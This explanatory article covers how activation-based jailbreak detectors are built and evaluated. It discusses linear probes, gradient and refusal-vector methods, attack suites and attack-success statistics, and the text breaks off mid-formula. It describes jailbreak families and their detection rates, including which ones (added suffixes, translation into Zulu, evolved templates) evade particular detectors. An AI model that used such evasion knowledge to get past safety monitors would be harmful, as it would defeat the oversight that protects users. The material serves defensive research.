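# How activation-based jailbreak detectors are tested for attack success and false refusals

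## What is an activation-based jailbreak detector?

An activation-based jailbreak detector is a classifier that scores a prompt or a whole exchange using a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the text. If the score is high enough, the detector flags the input as a likely attempt to get around the model's safety training. Anthropic and Google have both built such detectors for their commercial models, and academic groups have published many more for small models that anyone can download.

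A jailbreak is an input written to make a chat model give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with making a weapon. It usually rewords a harmful request or wraps it in other text. A harmful request made outright is not a jailbreak in this sense, because a well-trained model refuses it, but most developers want a detector to catch it too. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also considers harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. A good detector lets these through along with ordinary prompts, and flags both outright harmful requests and jailbreaks.

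Researchers do not all draw these distinctions the same way. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, look more broadly for conversations, including legitimate requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. Two detectors with similar descriptions can therefore have different targets, and comparing their results means little without checking what the labels stood for.

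### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 8,000 vectors before the model generates any output.

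Safety training gives a reason to expect useful evidence in a model's activations. A model that answers one request and refuses another must compute something different for the two somewhere in its layers. That difference may remain even when a request is reworded in a way that would fool a filter looking for suspicious phrases. Much of the testing of these detectors is meant to find out whether it remains under every such change.

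### A linear probe, step by step

The simplest design is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to build one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The developer starts with prompts labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, runs each one through the model, and saves the activations at a chosen layer, often one near the middle.

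The quality of the labelled prompts matters a lot. When McKenzie's group asked GPT-4o to write training examples directly, the examples relied on a few words that gave away their labels. A probe trained on them could have learned to detect those words instead of the concept. The group changed how it generated examples and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily.

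Next comes the fitting. Call the vector for one token x. The probe has a weight for each number in x, collected in a vector w, and one further number b. Its score is

σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. After b is added, the sigmoid function σ maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations instead of thousands, let x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w·x is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, adding b gives 0.3, and the score is about 0.57. Fitting the probe means searching for the w and b that give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores. The standard penalty for an example with score p and label y is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which grows steeply as p approaches the wrong label.

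A score of 0.57 does not necessarily mean a 57% chance of harm, even though it looks like a probability. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were poorly calibrated, so they did not treat 0.5 as the natural point of uncertainty.

Researchers still choose the layer partly by trial and error. McKenzie's group chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, and found that probes using fewer layers missed more attacks.

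A prompt has many tokens, and the detector needs one score for all of them. Averaging is the obvious method, but a short harmful passage in a long document then hardly moves the result. Taking the maximum avoids that, at the price of letting one freak token condemn the whole prompt. A moving average is a compromise. Writing s_t for the score of token t, it computes

EMA_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·EMA_(t−1), starting from EMA_0 = 0,

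and takes the highest value reached. Suppose α is 0.5 and six tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.37, the maximum 0.9 and the peak of the moving average 0.69. If only one token scores 0.9 and the other five 0.1, the maximum is still 0.9, while the moving average peaks at 0.49. A detector that flags anything above 0.6 would flag both prompts under the maximum, neither under the mean, and only the one with the sustained signal under the moving average.

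No pooling method works best in every case. McKenzie's group found that the plain mean came close to the best methods, which learn how much weight to give each token, while using only the last token's score did badly. Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context. The mean does poorly, however, when a request for a dangerous recipe is buried in pages of harmless text. Kramár's group designed new kinds of probe specifically for very long inputs.

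The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. Developers often set it using a calibration set of harmless examples that were not used in training. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as a quantile. If the developer accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, the threshold is the score that 5% of the calibration set exceeds, so in a set of 200, ten examples score above it.

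### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Once the detector has a threshold, it can err by missing an attack or flagging a harmless prompt. A test might contain 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless prompts.

| Input | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Share flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Attacks | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% (detection rate) |
| Harmless prompts | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 0.5% (false-positive rate) |

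The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks in ordinary use, so even a false alarm rate of half a percent can make most flags false. If a service receives a million harmless prompts and 100 attacks in a day, the detector in the table raises 5,000 false alarms and catches 80 attacks, so fewer than 2% of its flags are real attacks. The 20 attacks it misses may not all produce harmful answers, since the model behind the detector may still refuse some of them.

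### Gradients, refusal words and reference banks

Other designs also compare a score with a threshold, but they differ from the probe in how they compute the score and which examples they need.

GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter its error in predicting a given text. The method pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for that pair. Xie and colleagues observed that harmful prompts paired with "Sure" produce similar gradients in certain parts of the model, while harmless prompts do not. They looked for those parts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model by splitting its gradients into about 2.5 million rows and columns and keeping the ones that best separated two harmful prompts from two harmless ones. The average gradient of the two harmful prompts serves as the reference. A new prompt's score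 is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. The basic version needs only these four example prompts, but a variant, GradSafe-Adapt, also trains a logistic regression on labelled data from the setting where it will be used. The method depends on the model's own safety training. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, the area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect, and guessing would give about 0.44) was 0.936 with the chat model and 0.574 with the version of Llama-2 that had no safety training.

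Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *HiddenDetect* to look for signs of refusal in the activations of models that take images as well as text. They collected words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and marked them in a vector with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, the detector maps the activations of the prompt's last token into the same vocabulary space and measures their cosine similarity with the refusal vector, which shows roughly how close the model is to refusing at that layer. The detector then adds up the similarities across the range of layers that best separates a handful of safe and unsafe example prompts. It needs no fitted weights, only the refusal words and these examples.

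Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a method by Zhang and colleagues, compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt, using the last token's activations, and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless, and 8.5 if three harmful prompts rank ahead of the ten harmless ones. The averages from all the layers form the prompt's path. Zhang and colleagues expect harmless prompts to stay near harmless reference prompts at every layer, and jailbreaks to start near the harmful ones and move away from them in later layers. MTK detects unusual paths with an isolation forest, an algorithm that gives high scores to points that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest. The forest learns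 what harmless paths look like and flags those that differ.

MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, which is useful because new ones keep appearing. It does need the bank, and a quarter of the harmless half consists of innocent prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Tehabsim and colleagues, who examined the released code, stress that the forest measures how far a prompt departs from the harmless pattern, not how malicious it is, so an attack whose path looks ordinary will get an ordinary score. For comparison, they also trained a linear probe, a quite different kind of detector, on the same 1,600 prompts.

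### Why developers want them

The main attraction of activation-based detectors is that they can need little extra computation. A common safeguard is a second language model that reads and judges the conversation, which can be expensive. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations that the guarded model already computes, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that covers 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. This advantage is smaller for GradSafe, which must compute gradients that aren't needed to generate text.

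In the 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared monitors that need little extra compute with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which requested information on biological weapons. They tested them on about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous biology questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier safeguard. The harmless prompts included many borderline cases, so false alarms should be more frequent there than in everyday traffic. They summarised each detector by its detection rates at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, spaced so that the low end counted fully.

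A probe with a moving average performed better than a dedicated classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but worse than one that uses 9%. The same kind of probe with a plain mean did worse than the smallest classifier in the study, which uses 0.6%. Appending a question about biological harm to the prompt and probing the activations at the end of the question worked about as well as the moving average but used more compute. The best low-compute monitor was a copy of the model's last layer retrained as a classifier, rather than a probe. It roughly matched a dedicated classifier that uses 25%.

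The group also put monitors that use little compute in front of one that uses much more. If the first stage uses c₁ compute, the second uses c₂, and a fraction f of harmless traffic reaches the second, the total is c₁ + f·c₂. With a first stage at 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, a second at 100% and f at 5%, the total is 5.1%. These two-stage systems cut compute more than tenfold with little loss in detection. Some did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone, apparently because the two stages made different mistakes. The abstract of *Activation Monitoring* also reports that probes' errors are uncorrelated with text classifiers' errors, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other.

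In the Anthropic comparison, the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the company kept the design of its largest model confidential. A more serious limitation is that the people who wrote the 2,500 attack prompts were targeting different classifiers and didn't know about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might be weaker under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating, but *Activation Monitoring* reports that activation monitors resisted adversarial attacks better than text classifiers did. The Anthropic comparison cannot settle this disagreement, because it included no adaptive attacker, someone who changes the attack in response to the defence.

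### Reading the prompt or the answer

All the detectors in that comparison read only the prompt, as do GradSafe, HiddenDetect and MTK. They can therefore flag a prompt before the model writes anything. Prompts also make up most of the text that a service processes, so savings matter most there. But a harmful purpose may become clear only as the model writes its answer, and a detector that reads only the prompt will miss it.

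The alternative is to score the answer as the model writes it. The activations for each new token carry information from the prompt, so a probe on the answer also picks up the context. Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to complete exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless passage and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training pushes the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, since half the copies are labelled harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless. They also averaged over 16 tokens at a time so that a brief spike in the score would not stop a harmless answer.

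### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a detection is to refuse, by blocking the prompt or cutting off the answer. Every false positive then affects a user, so the false-positive rate has to be very low, and probes can perform poorly at such low rates. At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. They conclude that the probes and most of the language models they tested could not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

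A flagged conversation can instead go to a larger classifier, as in the two-stage system that guards Claude. A mistaken flag then uses some extra computation, and McKenzie and colleagues think even a false-positive rate of 20 to 40% may be tolerable in a first filter. Kramár's group also sent some prompts to a second stage, using two thresholds. Prompts that score low pass, those that score high count as attacks, and a language model classifies those in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

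The developer can also only log the flag and let the conversation continue. This suits a detector that is still being tested, or a search for accounts that are flagged repeatedly but have sent no single message that would justify a refusal.

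## Which attacks should a test contain?

Researchers usually take the attacks for a detector test from an attack suite rather than writing them all themselves. A suite combines a collection of harmful requests with several attack families. Each family is a group of jailbreaks built by the same method. The share of attacks a detector catches can depend heavily on which families the test includes. When Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK on twelve families with the same model and threshold, it caught 96% of the prompts in one family and 3% in another.

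### How a suite is built

A test suite begins with a list of plain harmful requests. Researchers then alter every request using each family of attacks, for example by translating it, setting it in a role-play or adding a string of characters to the end. With 100 requests and ten families, this gives 1,000 attack prompts. Researchers send these to a named model, and a judge (a person, another model or a set of rules) decides which answers are harmful.

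Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write this in symbols in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. P is a plain request, τ is the change that the attack makes to it, and L is the model under test. The attack prompt is τ(P), the model's answer is L(τ(P)), and the judge J scores that answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. L₀ is the model on which the attack's developers worked out τ. It can be the same model as L, but in many tests it is different.

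If a detector reads only the prompt, researchers can calculate its detection rate without generating the guarded model's answers. They run each attack prompt τ(P) through the model and score the activations. This saves time, but it doesn't show whether the flagged prompts would have worked as attacks on that model.

It also helps to include the plain requests with no attack applied. If a detector flags a plain request but misses the same request inside an attack, the attack caused the miss. If it misses both, it failed to recognise the request itself.

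### The collections of 2023 and 2024

Many test suites still draw on AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023 with a method for generating attack suffixes automatically. Its most widely used part is a list of 520 short instructions about subjects such as malware, fraud and weapons. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) explains that the attacker's original goal was to find one string of text that would make a model try to comply with as many of these instructions as possible. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), other researchers then adopted the list as a general test of refusal. That use made its repetitiveness more of a problem. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520. They also say that a language model generated the list, while *Refusal Evaluation* says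 that Zou and colleagues curated it by hand.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to compare automated attack methods. They found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Their 510 requests consist of 200 that resemble AdvBench's, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that refer to an accompanying passage and 110 that refer to an image. They removed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, such as writing encryption functions, and tried to include requests for help that an attacker could not easily find elsewhere. One of them searched Google and found answers to 10 of 20 random AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 HarmBench requests with an accompanying passage.

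Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) were more concerned with reproducibility. In *JailbreakBench*, they published an archive of attack prompts and model answers so that others could rerun the attacks. They also published 100 harmful requests on ten topics from OpenAI's usage policies, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about which businesses have illegally used charitable donations.

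Souly's group built StrongREJECT because they suspected that researchers were exaggerating how well their jailbreaks worked. Vague or unanswerable requests make it easy to exaggerate, since a judge has little to check the answer against. StrongREJECT's 313 requests are specific and fall into six categories, and the major providers' latest models refused them. A person with internet access should be able to write a good answer to any of them within an hour, which makes grading easier and avoids publishing dangerous information. Mazeika's group wanted nearly the opposite from their requests with accompanying passages. Easily checked requests are useful for measuring whether an attack works at all, but the harder requests are closer to the real task of a detector meant to stop help that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

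The collections also overlap. AdvBench supplied 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests and about a tenth of StrongREJECT's, so good results on all of them come partly from the same requests.

### What newer suites changed

By late 2025 some suites had become large toolkits. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) has only 342 attack samples but combines 19 attack methods with 29 defences and 19 ways of evaluating the answers. A survey, *SoK* (2026), criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on a single success rate. Its framework also measures whether an attack gives stable results across repeated runs and works on other models. The survey reports that these measurements often contradict conclusions drawn from the success rate alone.

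Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) chose the requests for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* from about 12,000 prompts in an existing safety benchmark. They sent the prompts to 12 models and kept only those that at least two models answered unsafely, which was some evidence that a prompt could lead to harm. For each of 11 kinds of harm, they then took the 75 prompts that the most models had answered safely, because a jailbreak's effect can be seen only where a model would normally answer safely. Two reviewers picked 24 from each set of 75, for a total of 264, preferring short, clear requests that would survive every kind of transformation.

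The attacks come from a taxonomy that sorts single-prompt jailbreaks by how they work, with eight categories and 17 finer mechanisms. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks, at least one from each category, and reported results for eleven because their automated judge could not handle the other. Some of the 17 mechanisms therefore have no attack, but the taxonomy lets readers see how broad the coverage is, whereas a plain list of ten attacks might contain ten versions of the same idea.

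Maple's group also kept the MLCommons attack prompts secret. Chao's group had argued for open prompts so that anyone could repeat a test, but Maple's group worry that developers will train their models on known prompts and raise their scores without making the models more robust. The same concern applies to detectors, since a probe trained on a public suite may learn its templates. Secrecy prevents outside researchers from running new detectors on the MLCommons prompts, although MLCommons allows authorised auditors and researchers to inspect them.

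### Varying the request as well as the attack

A family can contain hundreds of prompts and still test very little. One family that came with MTK's code has 500 prompts, all built around the same harmful request and differing mainly in the string of characters at the end. MTK caught 11.4% of them on Llama-2, and the usual 95% interval for 500 independent prompts would run from roughly 9% to 14%. We can use that interval to estimate how often MTK would catch this one request with new endings, but we learn almost nothing from it about other requests.

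The effective sample size gives a sense of how much information is missing. If n prompts come in groups of m that share a request, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. With 500 prompts in a single group and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody has reported the real correlation for this family, but even a value of 0.01 would bring it down to 83.

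Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set of 850 distinct requests, 520 from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI, another list of harmful instructions. They kept the family's template and gave each request one of the released endings. MTK's detection rate hardly changed, at 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 (0.2% before), 1.8% on Vicuna (2.6% before) and 99.9% on Mistral (100% before). The original result had not depended on the one request, but no one could have known this from the original 500 prompts.

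They then removed the endings and ran the same requests again. MTK caught more than 90% of them on both Llama models, so the endings had caused most of the misses there, but it still caught only 7% on Vicuna. The new set is also flawed, because MTK's reference bank includes 100 AdvBench prompts and some of the same requests probably appear in the test.

### Languages, long inputs and conversations

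Attacks that people have actually used are an obvious addition because they show what people try, but they go out of date. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular template from a public jailbreak website. It worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an early open chat model, but on none of those to Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. A detector test made up of old attacks may therefore be too easy.

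Most of the requests in these collections are in English. To test other languages, researchers commonly translate them by machine, but the results are not necessarily attacks that a speaker of the language would write. *TukaBench* (2026) is a jailbreak benchmark for African languages that is meant to reflect local culture. A test in other languages also needs harmless prompts in those languages, because if every Zulu prompt is an attack, a detector can score perfectly on those prompts by flagging all Zulu text.

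Prompt length also matters, because averaging over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. AdvBench's requests are short, and Maple's group deliberately preferred short ones. An attack may add text around them, but usually far less than a contract or a code repository contains. The HarmBench requests that come with a passage are closer to that length. Developers whose users paste in whole documents need test prompts that place harmful requests inside documents of similar length.

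Each test in the MLCommons benchmark is one prompt and one answer, so the benchmark has no attacks that build up over several messages. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) cites SafeDialBench, a 2026 benchmark that uses several kinds of jailbreak in multi-turn dialogues. Recorded conversations are a problem for testing activation-based detectors because the answers may come from a different model, and the guarded model might have refused at the second message. The tester has to let the guarded model write its own replies to see the activations that would occur in use.

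### The harm that the detector is meant to stop

Some requests on lists of harmful prompts are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. In that comparison, Llama-2 had answered 31% of them and Vicuna 52% without any attack. The set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of its ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade. A detector that sensibly ignored the other nine would be marked down for missing them.

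Even a well-made general collection may not suit a particular detector. Anthropic's comparison of low-compute monitors concerned biological weapons, and the detection rate on requests for defamatory articles would be irrelevant to judging a detector built for that purpose. *Frontier* collections such as FORTRESS, which *Beyond Binary Labels* also cites, concentrate on national security and public safety. Maple's group cover 11 kinds of harm but leave out specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions, because under their standard the model only has to add a disclaimer to its answer.

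A developer therefore needs to write down what the detector should flag before choosing the test requests. Testing on the broad collections can then show whether it also flags other kinds of harm, which the developer may or may not want.

### Attacks that work on the model under test

A well-known attack can fail on the model that the detector protects. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to avoid duplicates. In one of the three evaluations, a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. By its scores, persuasive rewording worked on every request to Vicuna but on only 22% of those to Llama-2. An attack that automatically evolves its templates succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna and on none to Llama-2.

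Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as success, but in only 2.7% when a language model scored the answers. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. The 2.7% is uncertain because they had not checked the language model's scores against human labels, but those 31 answers were clearly no use to an attacker.

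When Souly and colleagues collected answers for human grading, few of their 17 jailbreaks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama-2, so they had to add a model without safety training to get enough harmful answers. In the MLCommons results, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the plain requests.

Including failed attacks in a test can make an activation-based detector look better than it is, because a prompt that the guarded model refuses probably leaves a clearer signal in the activations. Suppose a test has 100 attack prompts, of which 20 get harmful answers when there is no detector. The detector flags 78 of the 80 failed attacks and 2 of the 20 successful ones. Its detection rate is 80%, but 18 of the 20 harmful answers still get through.

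A test should still include failed attacks, because a developer may want to know who is trying to break the model, and an attempt that fails today may succeed after an update. But the detection rate for successful attacks should be reported separately. Tehabsim's group cautiously describe their figures as detection of attack prompts, not prevention of harmful answers. Only three of 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful gave help that someone could act on, which justifies their caution.

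### Replaying attacks from another model

Some attacks use software to try many versions of a prompt and keep those that come closest to jailbreaking a particular model, which produces a prompt fitted to that model. Downloading these prompts takes much less work than repeating the search, so researchers often replay them on other models.

Chao and colleagues generated attack suffixes on Vicuna, where they succeeded on 80% of requests. The same suffixes succeeded on 47% with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. A different attack, which searched by querying GPT-4 directly, succeeded on 78%. Because the two attacks use different methods, the gap can't be attributed entirely to replaying suffixes made for another model. Still, the 78% result shows that the 4% is a poor measure of GPT-4's resistance to a determined attacker.

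The same thing happens with defences. When Chao's group defended Vicuna by randomly altering characters in the prompt and replayed the suffixes, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 4%, but nobody had searched for suffixes that would survive the alterations. The group points out that replaying attacks from the undefended model gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. An activation-based detector tested on old prompts has the same advantage, because nobody designed those prompts to evade it.

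Replaying can also make a detector look worse than it is. Tehabsim's set of 850 reused endings from the released data, with no new search for each request or model. Some prompts that MTK missed may no longer have worked, so missing them would have done no harm. Running the prompts on the guarded model and grading its answers would show which ones still worked.

To compare models fairly, Maple's group exclude any model that helped to build or tune the attacks, since the prompts would fit it unusually well. They later found that they had included one such model by mistake, but calculated that removing the attack concerned would not change the model's grade. The exclusion is sensible for a ranking, but it means that when an attack depends on a search, every remaining model faces prompts fitted to some other model. A developer who wants to know how well a particular system holds up needs to repeat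 the search on that system.

### Why each family needs its own result

Some attack families are too small to support a firm conclusion. One family in Tehabsim's test has 19 persuasive rewordings written by GPT-3.5. On Llama-2, MTK caught 14 of them, or 74%. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 91%, because a detector with a true rate anywhere in that range could plausibly catch 14 out of 19. Catching one more or one fewer would have changed the result by five percentage points. With 500 independent prompts, the same 74% would have an interval of about 70% to 78%, and around 300 would be enough to narrow the interval to five points either way.

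Averages hide these differences in size and much larger differences in detection. The table shows some of MTK's results on two models, at a threshold that allows false alarms on 5% of real users' prompts.

| Attack family, by type | Prompts | Caught on Llama-2 | Caught on Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Added suffix, one repeated request | 500 | 11% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 500 | 3% | 69% |
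| Automatically evolved templates | 500 | 94% | 11% |
| Request split into parts | 500 | 58% | 12% |
| Jailbreaks collected in the wild | 80 | 96% | 94% |
| Persuasive rewording by GPT-3.5 | 19 | 74% | 37% |
| Mean of all twelve families | | 57% | 61% |

The two means in the bottom row are close, but they don't show how differently MTK performs on the two models. On Llama-2, it misses most of the suffix attacks and catches nearly all the evolved templates, and on Mistral it does the reverse.

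The mean also depends on what counts as a family. Three of the twelve families are persuasive rewordings by different models. Together they contain 100 of the 3,272 prompts in the Llama-2 test, about 3%, but account for a quarter of the weight in the mean. If every prompt counted equally, the Llama-2 figure would be 51%. Without the suffix and translation families, the same detector's mean would have been 67%.

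No single mix of attack families is correct. Weighting families by how often they appear in traffic can underweight the ones a detector misses, because attackers who can try several methods will keep the one that works. A family with a low detection rate therefore matters even if it is rare today, provided that its attacks work on the guarded model.

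## How is a reduction in attack success measured?

An attack on a guarded model succeeds when the model writes a harmful answer that reaches the attacker without the detector flagging the exchange. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Comparing this rate with the rate for the same model without the detector shows how much protection the detector adds.

A detector's detection rate does not show how much it reduces attack success. Suppose researchers send a model 1,000 attack prompts, and 200 of them get harmful answers without a detector. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000, but 60 of the 100 it misses are among those 200. If flagged prompts are blocked, attack success falls from 20% to 6%, a 70% reduction, although the detection rate is 90%.

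| Attack prompts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Share flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Work on the undefended model | 140 | 60 | 200 | 70% |
| Fail on the undefended model | 760 | 40 | 800 | 95% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

Attack success falls from 20% to 6%, a drop of 14 percentage points, or 70% of the original rate. The detection rate is higher, at 90%, because it also counts the 760 of 900 flagged prompts that would have failed without the detector.

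If a detector only blocks prompts, the relative reduction in attack success equals its detection rate among the attacks that work without it. If 200 attacks work and the detector blocks 140 of them, the reduction is 70%. The overall detection rate only sets limits on this figure. If we knew only that the detector missed 100 attack prompts, the reduction could be anywhere from 50%, if all 100 were working attacks, to 100%, if none were. Readers also need the attack success rates with and without the detector, since a 70% reduction could be from 20% to 6% or from 1% to 0.3%. They need the false-positive rate as well, because a detector that flags every prompt cuts attack success to zero.

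Detectors that score an answer while the model is writing it make it harder to say when an attack has been stopped. Cunningham and colleagues grade the whole answer for harm, but count the attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point. By then the attacker may have read several paragraphs, and they acknowledge that this method may understate attack success. A stricter test would grade only the text that appeared before the flag.

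### The paired design

A fair test keeps the prompts, the model and its sampling settings the same and changes only whether the detector acts. This is a paired design, because each prompt has one result with the detector and one without. Sampling is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. If researchers generate new answers for the run with the detector, some of the difference between the two attack success rates will be due to chance.

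A detector that only blocks does not change what the model writes, so researchers can generate every answer once, grade it without looking at the detector's score, and then remove the flagged answers from the count of successful attacks. In the example above, the 14-point drop has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points when both rates come from the same 1,000 answers, and about 2.9 points when they come from two separate sets of 1,000. Researchers must generate new answers to test a defence that rewrites the prompt or retrains the model, because such a defence changes what the model writes.

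The relative reduction is less certain, because it depends only on the 200 attacks that worked. Its 95% interval runs from about 63% to 76%. If only ten of the 1,000 attacks had worked and the detector had caught seven, the reduction would still be 70%, but the interval would run from about 35% to 93%. A large suite of attacks can therefore give a very imprecise estimate of the relative reduction if most of them fail even without the detector.

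Cunningham and colleagues used a similar design to compare a probe with two separate text classifiers. They ran all three on the same 7,000 or so exchanges, in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each threshold so that the detector would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. With the best probe, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than with the smaller text classifier and almost as low as with the larger one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Although all three detectors refused the same share of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

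The group also took a weighted average of the scores from the probe and the larger text classifier, and the combination did better than either one alone. They chose the weights that worked best on the test exchanges themselves, which slightly inflates the combination's measured performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### Why the test needs a text-only baseline

Comparing a guarded model with an unguarded one shows that a detector helps, but not that it needs to read activations, because a method that looks only at the text might reduce attack success as much. Tehabsim and colleagues included a text-only baseline, windowed perplexity, which uses a language model to measure how improbable successive stretches of a prompt are. Strings of near-random characters score very high.

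With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, this simple baseline caught every prompt in one family of suffix attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. The four tested detectors that use the model's internal signals each caught at most 0.2%. On Vicuna, the baseline caught 25%, and GradSafe, which uses gradients, caught 10%. The three detectors that read activations each caught at most 0.4%.

Perplexity does much worse on attacks written in fluent language. Even so, its average detection rate over all twelve families on Llama-2 was 17%, ahead of MTK at 12.5% and HiddenDetect at 8%, though behind GradSafe at 22% and a linear probe at 36%. HiddenDetect was at a disadvantage because the group had to adapt it from models that also take images. Detection rates don't measure how many of the prompts would have worked. But on this model, two fairly elaborate detectors detected a smaller share of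 attacks on average than perplexity, which ignores the model's safety training.

### How many attempts does the attacker get?

A refused attacker can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The measured reduction also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a detector cuts the success rate of a single attempt from 5% to 1%, a reduction of 80%. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 99% without the detector and 63% with it, a reduction of only 36%. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports only one should state how many attempts it allowed.

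Attempts to jailbreak a guarded model are often not independent. A detector that reads only the prompt gives the same prompt essentially the same score every time, so a flagged prompt will be flagged again if it is resent, while a prompt the detector missed will reach the model again and give it another chance to comply. Researchers therefore need to say whether "100 attempts" means 100 different prompts or 100 answers to one prompt.

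Requests also differ in how easy they are to get answered. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance, or that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, 100 attempts still succeed on only 1% of requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average chance of success is α/(α + β), and for large N the share of requests that the attacker breaks at least once is approximately

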